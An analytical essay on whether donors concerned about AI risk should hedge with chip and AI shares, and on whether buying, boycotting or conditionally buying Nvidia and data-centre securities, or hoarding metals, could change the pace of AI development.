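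Roth Tran also acknowledges that managers may find the shares distasteful, that donors may object, and that buying the shares may help the company grow. The last concern raises the general question of how buying shares affects their price. Donor objections are a smaller problem than they seem, since 64% of American foundations received no donations in 2011. She told AEA that hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", meaning those with a single well-defined cause.

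### Hillebrandt's extension to AI

In 2018 Hauke Hillebrandt wrote about the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum and applied it to many other causes. He suggested that a donor who fears AI could buy shares in companies that might speed it up and give the profits to groups that guard against its risks.

His numerical example is about climate change. A donor has $1 million to invest, and the world will warm by either 1°C or 4°C, with equal probability. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 in both cases. Oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Each $1,000 spent on the climate buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. Profits from the ordinary portfolio therefore buy 500 or 5,000 healthy years, an average of 2,750. Profits from the oil shares buy 100 or 6,000, an average of 3,050. On average, the oil shares do 11% more good even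 though they earn 30% less.

The 11% improvement depends on the donor spending only the year's profit. If the donor spends the whole endowment, the hedge still adds 300 years of healthy life, but the total is about 58,000, so the improvement is only half a per cent, even though the example assumes money becomes ten times as useful in the bad case.

Hillebrandt prefers companies that cause the harm to companies that only do well when it happens. For a health agency, tobacco shares would be a better hedge than shares in medical device makers, because tobacco sales lead to illness more reliably, while devices may sell well even in years when people are healthy. Chipmakers fit this advice, since developers need chips to train and run better models. He also warns that the hedge may fail if AI advances too suddenly, and that a share price can keep rising after it is too late for money to help.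 One commenter on his essay thought that most of the challenge might be finding an asset that moves reliably with or against the value of donations, and this has turned out to be true for AI.

### What the covariance is worth

Let W be the donor's wealth and b the level of AI progress. The donor wants to maximise the expected value of U(W, b), the good that wealth W does in a world with progress b. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to b. Dividing Roth Tran's expression by the average value of a dollar turns it into a yearly rate. Compared with an investment that has the same expected return but doesn't move with AI progress, the hedge then adds approximately

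ρ × σ_a × σ_b

where ρ is the correlation between the asset's return and AI progress, σ_a is the volatility of the asset, and σ_b is the volatility of progress. If σ_b is 12%, progress will be within 12 percentage points of its usual rate in about two years out of three. *When to diversify?*, a later post on the same forum, calls this product the mission-correlated return, because it increases the expected good a portfolio does in the same way that a financial return would.

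If an asset has 25% volatility, its correlation with AI progress is 0.2, and progress has 12% volatility, the hedge adds 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points a year. If the correlation is 0.5 and progress has 20% volatility, the hedge adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. On a $1 million holding, these are equivalent to an extra $6,000 and $25,000 a year.

The covariance depends on surprises in the speed of AI progress, not on the average speed, so a donor who is certain that AI will advance very fast has nothing to hedge. The full calculation also has to include the risk of putting so much into one industry and the return the donor could have earned elsewhere.

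### Dickens's study

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, attempted the full calculation in 2022. In his model, donors start with a legacy asset, which is something they already own and would do better to sell, such as a large holding in one company. They can exchange it for a hedge, such as a basket of AI shares, or for the ordinary investment with the highest return for its risk. Dickens tried the global market portfolio of shares and bonds as the ordinary investment, as well as a factor portfolio, which is made up mainly of shares with features that have been associated with high returns in the past, such as a low price relative to the company's assets.

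| Asset | Expected return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 0.0 |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Hedge | 7% | 25% | varied |

Donors in the model start with half their money in the ordinary investment, half in the legacy asset and nothing in the hedge. They can borrow at 2% to bring any investment up to a volatility of 30%. Dickens then asks where the next dollar from the legacy asset should go, not how much of a hedge donors should eventually own.

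He estimated the volatility of AI progress using three proxies. The revenue of American industries between 1973 and 2013 had a volatility of 18% to 20%. AI benchmark scores since 1984, collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave about 15%. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of when general AI would arrive gave between 4% and 9%. The revenue data are plentiful but have little to do with AI, while the forecasts measure the right thing but cover only a short period.

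He then compared three measures of AI progress with an MSCI index of the world's chip shares and with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Two of the measures convert the size of new models into an expected improvement in performance, using a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its size.

| Measure of AI progress | Years | Chip shares | S&P 500 | Chip shares minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
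| Benchmark scores | 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Computing used in training | 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters | 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens concluded that there was no reason to prefer chip shares as a hedge, because the S&P 500 worked about as well. The last column weakens this conclusion. It shows the correlation for an investor who buys chip shares and bets against the S&P 500, which is above 0.4 on two of the three measures. So chip shares may have followed AI in a way that the rest of the market did not.

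But these correlations use yearly figures, with at most 14 data points for the first row and 10 for each of the others. With 10 points, a measured correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Dickens also looked at some 40 years of data on how industries' share prices moved with their own revenue, and found an average correlation of only 0.21. He thought a carefully chosen AI hedge could achieve a correlation of about 0.5 at most.

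The hedge looked worse than the factor portfolio even on optimistic assumptions. Whether it looked better than the global market portfolio depended on the correlation. The second column below gives the lowest correlation at which Dickens found the hedge favourable. The other two columns come from a first-order version of his model, which assumes that donors have also borrowed to raise the volatility of their existing ordinary investments to 30%.

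| Volatility of AI progress | Dickens's threshold | First-order estimate, risk aversion 2 | First-order estimate, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Below 10% | no plausible value | – | – |

Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a donor gets richer. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar does a quarter as much good once wealth has doubled, and with 1.5 it does about 35% as much. Dickens lists 1.5 in his assumptions but 2 in his appendix. His thresholds fit 2 much better, so he probably used 2.

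The first-order version also shows where the thresholds come from. With borrowing, the global market portfolio returns 12% and the hedge returns 8%, a gap of four points. But donors already have half their money in the global portfolio, so buying more of it adds more risk than buying something else. At a risk aversion of 2, this difference in risk offsets about 2.7 points of the gap. The hedge's covariance with AI progress has to make up the other 1.3 points.

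An investor's beliefs about returns matter at least as much to the decision to buy chip shares as their value as a hedge. Assuming 10% volatility of progress and a correlation of 0.2, Dickens found that the hedge had to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global portfolio, and by between 3 and 10 points to be a better choice than the factor portfolio. Anyone who shares Barnett's view of chip profits may easily expect chip shares to beat the market by more than one point, but then the purchase is mostly a bet on profits.

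Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar, and 60% confident that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. He also gave a 20% chance that he had missed something critically important. His modest confidence is appropriate given how little data he had.

The hedge may earn less than the normal return he assumes. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will take their income and buy AI shares as protection. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents wrote the rest. In the model's main example, sudden AI progress cuts the typical investor's consumption by 25%, which makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to them. AI companies' dividends also rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth.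 If investors think this has a 1% chance of happening each year, they will pay roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other companies' dividends.

According to the preface, one of the model's propositions, about blocking AI development, is wrong as stated, but the effect on prices rests on older work by other economists. The example shows that donors compete with other investors for the hedge, though its numbers are assumptions and don't measure how much of today's price comes from hedging. In such a market, a donor should hold more AI shares than other people only if fast AI progress raises the value of a donated dollar more than it raises the value of a dollar to everyone else.

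### Whether fast progress makes money more useful

The covariance formula assumed that an extra dollar becomes more valuable in proportion to AI progress. Dickens says he "basically made up" his utility functions and calls them a weak point of the model.

He argues for the assumption by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. If advanced AI is decades away, someone else will probably draw the same useful idea later, so funding the research now changes little, but if it is close, there may not be time for anyone else to draw it.

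Extra safety funding could instead matter more if AI arrives slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI safe takes $10 billion of research before AI arrives, and that the field will have spent $9.95 billion if AI comes in 2045 but only $3 billion if it comes in 2032. An extra $50 million then completes the needed research in the slow case but leaves it far short in the fast one. A donor who believed this should want assets that do well when AI progress is slow. Dickens mentions this possibility but doesn't adopt it, because people usually think an extra piece of research matters more when less has been done.

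He also tried a function that he thought might be more accurate, in which every dollar has some chance of solving the problem and wealth keeps growing until advanced AI arrives. With this function, hedging did worse than ordinary investing at every plausible setting.

Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. In a spreadsheet posted under Hillebrandt's essay, Jonas Vollmer assumed that money would be ten times as valuable if AI arrived soon, and found that the hedge was worth an extra 2% a year. Another forum user, who thought Vollmer had ignored the cost of volatility, lowered the AI portfolio's expected return from 4.7% to 1.3%, which turned the benefit into a loss of 1.1%. The user also pointed out that if money were a hundred times as valuable, the hedge would be worth an extra 24% a year. Nobody has evidence that would settle whether ten or a hundred is closer to the truth.

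### Donors who cannot borrow

Dickens's case against hedging depends heavily on donors being able to borrow. Without borrowing, the global market portfolio returns 5% and the hedge 7%, so the hedge does better even before counting any benefit from its covariance with AI. He accepts that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge with their next dollar. Part of the hedge's advantage comes from holding only shares, while the global market portfolio also includes bonds. A fund of world shares would earn about as much as the hedge at lower risk.

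How much donors should put into the hedge depends on how much they can borrow. Dickens calculated the best way for donors as a group to divide their money. When he assumed they could borrow without limit or cost, the best allocation was 5% to 24% of their wealth in the hedge and between three and five times their wealth in ordinary investments. When he capped total investments at twice their wealth, the best allocation had nothing in the hedge.

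Few charities could accept the risks this involves. Dickens calculates that an investor who had held American shares at 30% volatility, with $1.60 of shares for each dollar of their own, would have lost 96% between 1929 and 1932. A better diversified portfolio at the same volatility would have lost about 85% in the Depression. Situational Awareness borrowed even more heavily and nearly collapsed within a month. Dickens's headline result is therefore a poor guide for a foundation that won't borrow, and the choice is closer than his 70% suggests.

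### Chip shares and AI progress since 2022

Dickens's data end in 2021, when AI was a much smaller part of the chip business. Since then, spending on data centres has driven large gains in chip shares, so their correlation with AI progress could now be higher than he found. Their volatility has also risen, to 39% in the three years to July 2026. In the two cases above, the higher volatility would raise the benefit per dollar invested from 0.6 to 0.9 points and from 2.5 to 3.9 points. But a donor who wants to keep risk constant would have to buy fewer shares, which cancels the improvement.

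Some newer evidence suggests that share prices do respond to advances in AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use. In the five days around a leading developer's release of a new model, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%.

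This is encouraging for hedgers, though it measures how much people use AI rather than how capable it is. The exposed companies also weren't mainly chipmakers. Exposure was highest in retail, and the difference in returns between high-exposure and low-exposure companies remained when Borri and colleagues controlled for the returns on chip shares. The best hedge against fast AI progress may therefore include companies that use AI well, which a basket of chip shares leaves out.

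Chip shares can also fall because AI has advanced. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the market's response to two strong Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 had cost about $5.6 million, while a common estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Between 24 and 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of American-listed chip shares fell 9.1%, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, at prices close to those of its leading rivals, Nvidia fell 4.6% and the index fell 5.8%. Taboga does not claim that the models caused these falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and during the second one chip shares were already falling and the war between the US and Iran had escalated again.

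Still, the explanation for January 2025 is plausible, because developers can use better algorithms in place of some chips. If a donor buys chip shares to hedge against a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, that breakthrough could make the shares fall. The fall may not last, because cheaper AI attracts more users, and demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1. But a charity that had to sell during the week of the fall would have sold at a loss, just after an advance that made its work more urgent.

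### Whether the money arrives in time

A hedge against fast progress works only if investors notice the progress, donors then sell their shares, and researchers then use the money before AI becomes dangerous. Hillebrandt and Dickens both say that this requires a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over years before it far exceeds human abilities. Forecasters on Metaculus in 2022 gave a slow takeoff, on one definition, a 69% chance, but Dickens gave a fast one a 70% chance.

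Money takes time to turn into research, because grantmakers have to choose projects and the people they fund have to hire and train others. If fast progress doubles the value of each dollar spent on safety, but donors can spend only 40% of their gains before it is too late, a dollar of gains does 0.8 times as much good as in a normal year. The covariance is then negative, and the hedge does harm.

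Selling in stages as the shares rise and agreeing in advance on what to fund would help, but both reduce the hedge's potential gain, since a donor who sells half the shares after the first doubling gets only half the gain from the next. Chip shares therefore suit someone who expects several profitable years of rapid progress, with enough warning to spend the proceeds. In a takeoff that lasts a few months, money that donors have already spent will do more good than money still in shares.

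### When donors' wealth is already in AI

A donor's extra dollar also becomes less valuable when other donors get richer, because those donors fund the best projects first. *When to diversify?* therefore advises most effective altruists to avoid assets that other effective altruists already own in large amounts, but it makes an exception for people who give to a single cause. With a correlation of 0.3 and fairly low risk aversion, a donor who cares only about AI risk might reasonably keep 20% of a portfolio in AI shares.

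That exception is hard to defend if the other people who fund AI safety have most of their wealth in AI companies. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is proportional to b/F, where F is the total amount available for AI safety. If a boom doubles b but triples F, because the main donors own AI shares, an extra dollar is worth two thirds as much as before. If a slump cuts b by half and F by three quarters, an extra dollar is worth twice as much. In this example, the next donor does more good by owning something other than AI shares, even though donors as a group may be right to own them.

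*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, argues that donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares are likely to collapse in that case. Donors who own them would then have plenty of money when things go smoothly but little when they urgently need it. The only person to reply asks what happened to mission-correlated investing, which assumes instead that the shares rise as the need for money grows.

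The post addresses the counterargument that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI has turned out weaker than people expected, which would make safety money less urgent. It dismisses this by citing "the technical evidence", without giving details. Evidence that AI is capable would not be enough, because share prices depend on profits, and a price war could ruin AI companies even if their models are excellent.

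The counterargument isn't decisive either, because donors should consider how much good money does in each case as well as how likely the case is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI shares collapse because AI disappoints, and a 3% chance that they collapse because AI has done serious damage. Disappointment is then almost seven times as likely. But if a dollar does 20 times as much good after the damage as after the disappointment, the damage case accounts for three quarters of the expected good that money does in a collapse.

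Which side is right depends on how AI goes wrong. A dangerous system could be very profitable until shortly before it causes a catastrophe, and shareholders who sold their shares and donated in time would have had more money to prevent it. If a serious accident leads governments to restrict AI, the shares would fall just when safety researchers had a rare chance to influence the rules. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026, partly over fears of a slowdown, was a mild version of this. Chip shares can hedge against rapid, profitable progress, but a donor who also wants to act after an accident needs some money in cash or government bonds.

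## Whether buying or refusing Nvidia shares changes the pace of AI

A donor who buys shares as protection against fast AI progress might also help to cause it. In 2026 an investor wrote on an online forum that this worry had kept him from ever buying Nvidia shares. He was convinced that they would soar, but he also thought AI was more likely to turn out well if it advanced slowly.

He believes that a purchase speeds up AI by pushing up the share price. A company with a higher share price can raise money on better terms, take over other companies with fewer of its own shares, and pay staff in shares instead of cash. It then expands, and AI developers get more chips. He accepts that one person's purchase has a tiny effect, but wonders whether the effect might become noticeable if enough people did as he does.

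### How far a purchase moves the price

Anyone who buys Nvidia shares on the secondary market needs someone else to sell. Hillebrandt and Halstead (2018) argue in their *Impact investing report* that investors who care only about profit can cancel out any attempt to move a share price. They sell when the price rises above what they think the company is worth, and buy when it falls below. In a 2019 talk, Halstead gave the example of companies that join the S&P 500. Index funds then have to buy their shares, and the price is still higher three months later, but he thinks it probably returns to its old level within about six months.

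How far buying moves a share price depends on how strongly other investors respond to the change. If they sell ζ% of their shares when the price rises 1%, each dollar of buying adds 1/ζ dollars to the company's market value. Most economic models assume a very strong response. In these models, a government fund that bought 10% of the US stock market would raise prices by less than 1% (Koijen 2022, *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets*), which is less than 10 cents of market value for each dollar spent.

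*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates that each dollar invested in the stock market raises its value by about $5, at least fifty times as much. The paper attributes this to many large investors having little freedom to react to prices. For example, a pension fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares might have $80 in shares and $20 in bonds. If share prices rise by 10%, its shares are worth $88 out of $108, and it needs to sell only $1.60 of them to get back to 80%. If every investor followed this rule, buying $1.60 of shares would raise the market's value by $8, or $5 for each dollar spent.

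The effect on a single company should be smaller, because fund managers can swap one company's shares for another's more easily than they can leave the stock market. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts the long-run effect at about $1 of market value per dollar of shares bought, even when the buyer has no special information. This is hard to reconcile with Halstead's six months, and economists still disagree about it.

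### What a boycott does to the cost of capital

A lower share price matters to a company mainly because it raises its cost of capital. If some investors refuse a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. Projects that were barely worth doing are then no longer worthwhile.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large this effect is. Their formula uses the fraction of capital that refuses the shares, the fraction of companies it refuses, and the correlation between those companies' shares and all others. A textbook model with the same ingredients gives an increase in the required return of

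A × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × w × γ/(1 − γ)

Here A is investors' risk aversion, σ is the volatility of the refused shares, and ρ is their correlation with the rest of the market. The refused companies make up a fraction w of the market, and investors holding a fraction γ of all capital refuse them. The term σ²(1 − ρ²) is the part of the refused shares' risk that the remaining investors can't offset by adjusting their other shares.

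In the United States, socially conscious investors have less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. With γ = 2%, w = 25%, a risk aversion of 3, a volatility of 18% and a correlation of 0.95, the textbook formula predicts that their boycott raises the cost of capital by 0.48 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Berk and van Binsbergen estimate 0.44. In the textbook model, investors with 81% of all capital would have to join the boycott to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that divestment (selling shares in companies one opposes) has a significant effect only if over 80% of the market takes part.

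They also looked at companies that entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index because their social or environmental record had changed. The world's largest social index fund follows this index. Neither the companies' share prices nor their cost of capital moved much.

Halstead thinks 80% is too high, because investors can't move freely between markets. He suggests that a boycott of an industry that makes up 20% of the market might start to work somewhere between 20% and 80% participation.

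The estimate of 0.44 basis points also depends on the boycott covering a large, varied group of companies whose shares move almost in step with the rest of the market, whereas Nvidia is a single volatile company. If Nvidia makes up 3% of the market and its shares have a volatility of 50% and a correlation of 0.7 with other shares, a boycott by investors with 2% of capital raises its cost of capital by 2.3 basis points, about five times as much. In the dividend formula P = D/(r − g), with the cost of capital r four percentage points above the dividend growth rate g, this lowers the share price by about 0.6%. Each dollar of shares sold therefore lowers Nvidia's market value by roughly 30 cents, so even a conventional model gives an effect within a factor of about three of the $1 estimate.

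### $100 million of Nvidia shares

The table applies these figures to an investor who buys $100 million of Nvidia shares when the company is worth $3.30 trillion and a share costs $136.81, as in early December 2026.

| Basis of the estimate | Added market value per dollar bought | Rise in Nvidia's value | Rise in the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economic models (upper limit, whole market) | $0.10 | $10 million | 0.04 cents |
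| Boycott model applied to Nvidia | $0.30 | $30 million | 0.12 cents |
| *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, single company | $1 | $100 million | 0.4 cents |
| Gabaix and Koijen, whole market | $5 | $500 million | 2 cents |

The last row is almost certainly too high for a single company. Even so, it is a rise of only 0.015%.

None of the $100 million reaches Nvidia. A higher share price could help the company when it issues shares, but it issues few except to its own staff. According to its accounts for the year to January 2025, it paid staff about $4.7 billion in shares and spent $33.7 billion buying back shares. If the investor's purchase raises the price by 0.003%, as in the third row, Nvidia saves about $140,000 a year on staff pay but spends about $1 million more to buy back the same number of shares. Because it buys back more shares than it issues, the higher price leaves it with slightly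 less cash.

Nvidia's cost of capital changes too little to affect its plans. In the third row, it falls by about a hundredth of a basis point. A company that expects a 20% return from a new product will go ahead whether investors demand 10% or 9.9999%. *What Rising Interest Rates Mean for AI, Part 2* similarly argues that even a 5% rise in interest rates hardly matters if a project can return 150%. TSMC's factories also limit how many chips Nvidia can sell, so extra cash wouldn't quickly produce more of them.

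### $100 million for a data-centre company

Buying new shares or bonds from a company that is short of cash is different. CoreWeave wanted to raise up to $2.7 billion when it listed its shares in March 2025, but raised only $1.5 billion because investors wouldn't pay the price it asked. Two months later, it borrowed $2 billion at 9.25% interest. If investors won't fund a company in this position, it may not be able to build a data centre.

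If a chip costs $50,000 to buy and install, including its share of the building and power supply, $100 million from new shares pays for 2,000 chips. The new shares can also help the company borrow, because lenders want owners to put in some of the money themselves. If lenders provide $2 for each dollar of new shares, the company can install 6,000 chips in total. The $140,000 that Nvidia saved on staff pay would cover about three chips.

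But if this investor hadn't bought the bonds, others might have bought them at a slightly higher interest rate. If they would have supplied 90% of the money, the investor has added 200 chips rather than 2,000. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that an investor has the most effect by funding projects that would lose money at normal rates of return, since nobody else will. Refusing to fund a profitable project does little, because others are willing to fund it.

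The shortage of chips reduces the effect further. If TSMC is already making as many as it can, CoreWeave's 200 extra chips are 200 that Amazon or Microsoft doesn't get, and the total stays the same. The investor's money speeds up AI only if it leads to more factories or lets someone install chips that would have sat idle for lack of power.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises people who worry about AI not to invest in an AI company that "could plausibly be funding constrained", since investment gives such companies more money and more ambition. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share prices hardly affect their plans. A commenter in the forum discussion *Ethical AI investments?* similarly argues that Google is probably already spending as much as it usefully can and is limited more by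 the difficulty of finding talented people and good research directions, but that investing directly in private AI companies would be much worse.

Nvidia isn't on Mowshowitz's list, but its buybacks are large enough to meet his condition. The case for the cloud companies is weaker than when he wrote in 2023, because some of them now borrow to pay for data centres. The rule works better as a guide to buying new shares and bonds than as a ban on owning a company. Someone who buys existing CoreWeave shares from another investor gives CoreWeave no money, although a higher share price would help the company the next time it sells new shares.

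### Why the first dollar of divestment is cheap

The AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) accepts in *Analyzing divestment* that effects on prices matter and argues that they can be worth pursuing. He thinks the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective and that many people should own less of companies they consider harmful, because this costs them so little.

The reason is that an investor who already has the best mix of shares loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. Using the same symbols as before, the yearly cost of moving away from the best mix, after allowing for risk, is approximately

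½ × A × σ²(1 − ρ²) × d² × W

where W is the investor's wealth and d is the change in the fraction of it held in Nvidia. The cost grows with the square of d, while the effect on Nvidia grows only in proportion to it. With the earlier figures, an investor with $1 million, of which $30,000 is in Nvidia, can sell $3,000 of it at a cost of $1.72 a year. Selling all $30,000 costs $172 a year. The larger sale does ten times as much to the price but costs a hundred times as much.

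Other investors don't cancel out the whole effect, because they already own as much Nvidia as they want. Each extra share makes their wealth depend more on one company, so they will buy it only at a lower price. An investor who cared only about profit and didn't mind risk would buy until the price recovered, but few investors are like that. Christiano also suggests funds that bet against harmful companies while buying other shares, which would make divestment easier and more effective.

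This is a good argument for selling a little when one has no strong opinion about the price. It is much weaker for the investor on the forum, who expects Nvidia to do very well. If he has $1 million and thinks Nvidia will beat the market by five percentage points a year, his best holding is about $160,000, and owning none costs him the equivalent of about $4,900 a year. In the boycott model, his refusal lowers Nvidia's market value by about $48,000, which makes paying its staff in shares about $70 a year more expensive. He would almost certainly slow AI more, or make it safer, by buying the shares and giving away $4,900 a year.

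The ratio of benefit to cost can be excellent for the first dollar of shares sold, even when the benefit is far too small to notice. More people could join in, but each would bear the same costs, and selling beyond the first few dollars gets expensive quickly. Their effect might also fade. In a 2015 draft, Davies and Van Wesep show that people who push down a share price earn lower and riskier returns than the people who buy from them, so over time they own a shrinking share of all wealth and the price recovers.

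A public campaign may do more than the sales themselves. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) found that when pledges to sell fossil fuel shares went viral, the share prices of all high-emission companies fell, including those whose shares nobody had sold. Investors seem to have reacted to the message. But an AI campaigner can spread a message without selling anything, and Halstead thinks funding advocacy directly would be better.

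### Who runs the company, and what they gain

Davies and Van Wesep (2018), in *The unintended consequences of divestment*, find that divestment can also reward the managers it is meant to pressure. Most executives' pay depends on long-run profits and on the return on the company's shares, and a lower starting price makes high returns easier to earn. An executive who receives $10 million in shares gets 100,000 shares at $100 each, but about 105,000 if a boycott has cut the price to $95. If the price later returns to $100, the executive has gained more than $500,000 from the boycott.

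Davies and Van Wesep studied executives of companies that were likely divestment targets in 2015. Even large changes in share prices would have left most of them no richer or poorer, and most of those affected would have gained. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, differs from them because he owns more than 3% of his company. A lasting fall in its share price would cost him far more than he could gain from cheaper new shares. But a fall of 0.003% would take about $3 million off his fortune of roughly $100 billion.

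### Buying on conditions

A boycott gives a company no reason to behave better if investors will refuse its shares whatever it does. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, make this criticism of funds that avoid heavy polluters. A 1% change in a heavy polluter's emissions matters far more than a 100% change in a clean company's, yet the funds usually keep excluding a polluter that makes a small, difficult cut.

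*Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) compares a boycott with a promise to buy the shares if the company reforms. In its model, a harmful company plans to raise money and expand. Its manager can take an action that reduces the harm but lowers the company's value. A large investor, whose trades move the share price, cares about both profit and harm. A boycott leaves other investors holding all the shares, which lowers the price, so the company grows less. The promise rewards the manager with a higher share price for reforming, but the company also grows more.

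Whether a boycott or conditional buying does more good depends on how much the reform reduces harm. Suppose a boycott shrinks a chip company from 100 units to 98, while conditional buying lets it grow to 103. Each unit does one unit of harm unless the company reforms. If the reform cuts the harm per unit by 20%, conditional buying leaves 82.4 units of harm and the boycott leaves 98. If it cuts the harm per unit by only 2%, conditional buying leaves about 101, and the boycott is better. The two are equal when the cut is just under 5%.

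For a chip company, the reform could be a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or server that lets others verify or limit how it is used. An investor who thought such a feature would make AI much safer should prefer conditional buying, while one who thought any growth in chip production was disastrous should boycott.

But the company has to believe the promise, and an investor who cares only about harm has a reason to break it, because buying shares after the company has reformed would only help it grow. An investor who also wants profit has a reason to keep it. Caring more about harm can therefore lead to more of it. The investor on the forum would be more believable than a stricter opponent of AI because he wants to own Nvidia anyway, but Nvidia would not notice whether he bought its shares.

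Profit-seeking investors who can move prices weaken both strategies. In the model, such an investor buys half of the shares that the responsible investor leaves, which harms the boycott more. In the 2024 version of the paper, better disclosure helps conditional buyers because they can recognise reform more reliably. In another version, Edmans and colleagues assume that investors can't commit to future trades. Disclosure can then backfire, because the share price reflects the cost of reform more fully, which gives managers less reason to reform.

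Smaller investors can attach conditions to new capital more easily than to existing shares. Edmans and colleagues describe a model by Oehmke and Opp in which an investor accepts a loss on a bond that requires the company to use a cleaner technology. If a safety-minded lender charges a data-centre company 8.25% on $100 million instead of the 9.25% it would otherwise pay, the company saves $1 million a year and should be willing to accept a security requirement that costs less than that. Giving up $1 million a year is expensive for the lender, but a written condition is a much clearer form of influence than a 0.4-cent movement in Nvidia's share price.

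### Whether fewer chips would make AI safer

An investor who could change the supply of chips would still have to decide whether more or fewer chips would be better. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (Lovely, 2024) reports that many people who work on AI safety think more chips increase the danger in two ways. AI that matches human abilities would arrive sooner, and it might then improve faster because its developers would have plenty of computing power to expand it. Both would leave less time for research and regulation.

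The main counterargument concerns compute overhang, computing power that exists but that developers are not yet using for their most capable systems. When they find a better method, or a restriction ends, they can start using all of it at once. In February 2023 Sam Altman argued that building advanced AI early would probably lead to a slower takeoff, because it would leave less of an overhang. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. Lovely points out that this plan undercuts Altman's argument, since making many more chips would increase the overhang.

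People who oppose restrictions on AI use the same idea to argue that holding back now may cause a sudden jump later. The size of the jump depends on what is holding AI back. Suppose the number of chips normally doubles each year and better algorithms triple what each chip can do, so useful computing grows sixfold a year. If a law stops developers from using new chips for three years while factories keep making them, developers will have 16 times as many chips to use when the law ends in the fourth year. With that year's better algorithms, useful computing then grows 48-fold in a single year. If the factories were never built, there is no stockpile to release, and building the factories takes years.

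A boycott of chip shares would work through the second route, by discouraging new factories, so the overhang argument barely applies to it. A smaller jump could still happen if developers responded to scarcity by finding better algorithms and chips later became plentiful. The long construction time also limits the harm from buying. Even if a purchase in late 2026 somehow persuaded TSMC to build another factory, the extra chips would not arrive until around 2029. Someone who expects the most dangerous period before then has little reason to worry about this effect.

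### Hoarding metal and land

The investor on the forum also looks for assets that would do well in an AI boom while slowing it down. One idea is to buy and store metals that data centres and chips need, such as silver, germanium, gallium, indium and ruthenium. Mines produce these as by-products of other metals, so their supply depends mainly on the prices of those other metals and increases little when their own prices rise. He also considers copper, gold and tin, although mines can expand to produce more of these. He warns against buying shares in mining companies, because that would make the metals cheaper to extract and so speed AI up. In Eden and Mowshowitz's *How to make money off of AGI ethically*, a discussion about investing for an AI boom, one participant also bets that raw materials and refining will become a huge bottleneck.

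But metal is a small part of what AI costs. A data centre might use 30 tonnes of copper for each megawatt of power, which would cost $300,000 at $10,000 a tonne. That megawatt supports about $33 million of installed chips, if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts and costs $50,000. Doubling the price of copper would therefore make the data centre less than 1% more expensive. A $100 million purchase would also be small relative to the copper market, since it would buy 10,000 tonnes, or about 0.04% of what the world mines in a year.

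The markets for by-product metals are much smaller, so a rich hoarder could move their prices a lot. But a chip contains so little of these metals that its price would barely change. If each chip needed $5 of a metal and the metal's price tripled, the chip would cost $10 more to make. Only a physical shortage would stop production, and chipmakers could outbid almost every other user long before supplies ran out. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which gives it far more control over supply than any private investor could have. It has restricted exports since 2023, and spending on data centres has kept rising.

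Hoarding also makes the investor's two aims conflict. He slows AI, if at all, only while he keeps the metal off the market, but he has to sell it to make a profit. He would probably sell when prices are high because AI companies need more metal, and his stockpile would then be an overhang that adds to their supply.

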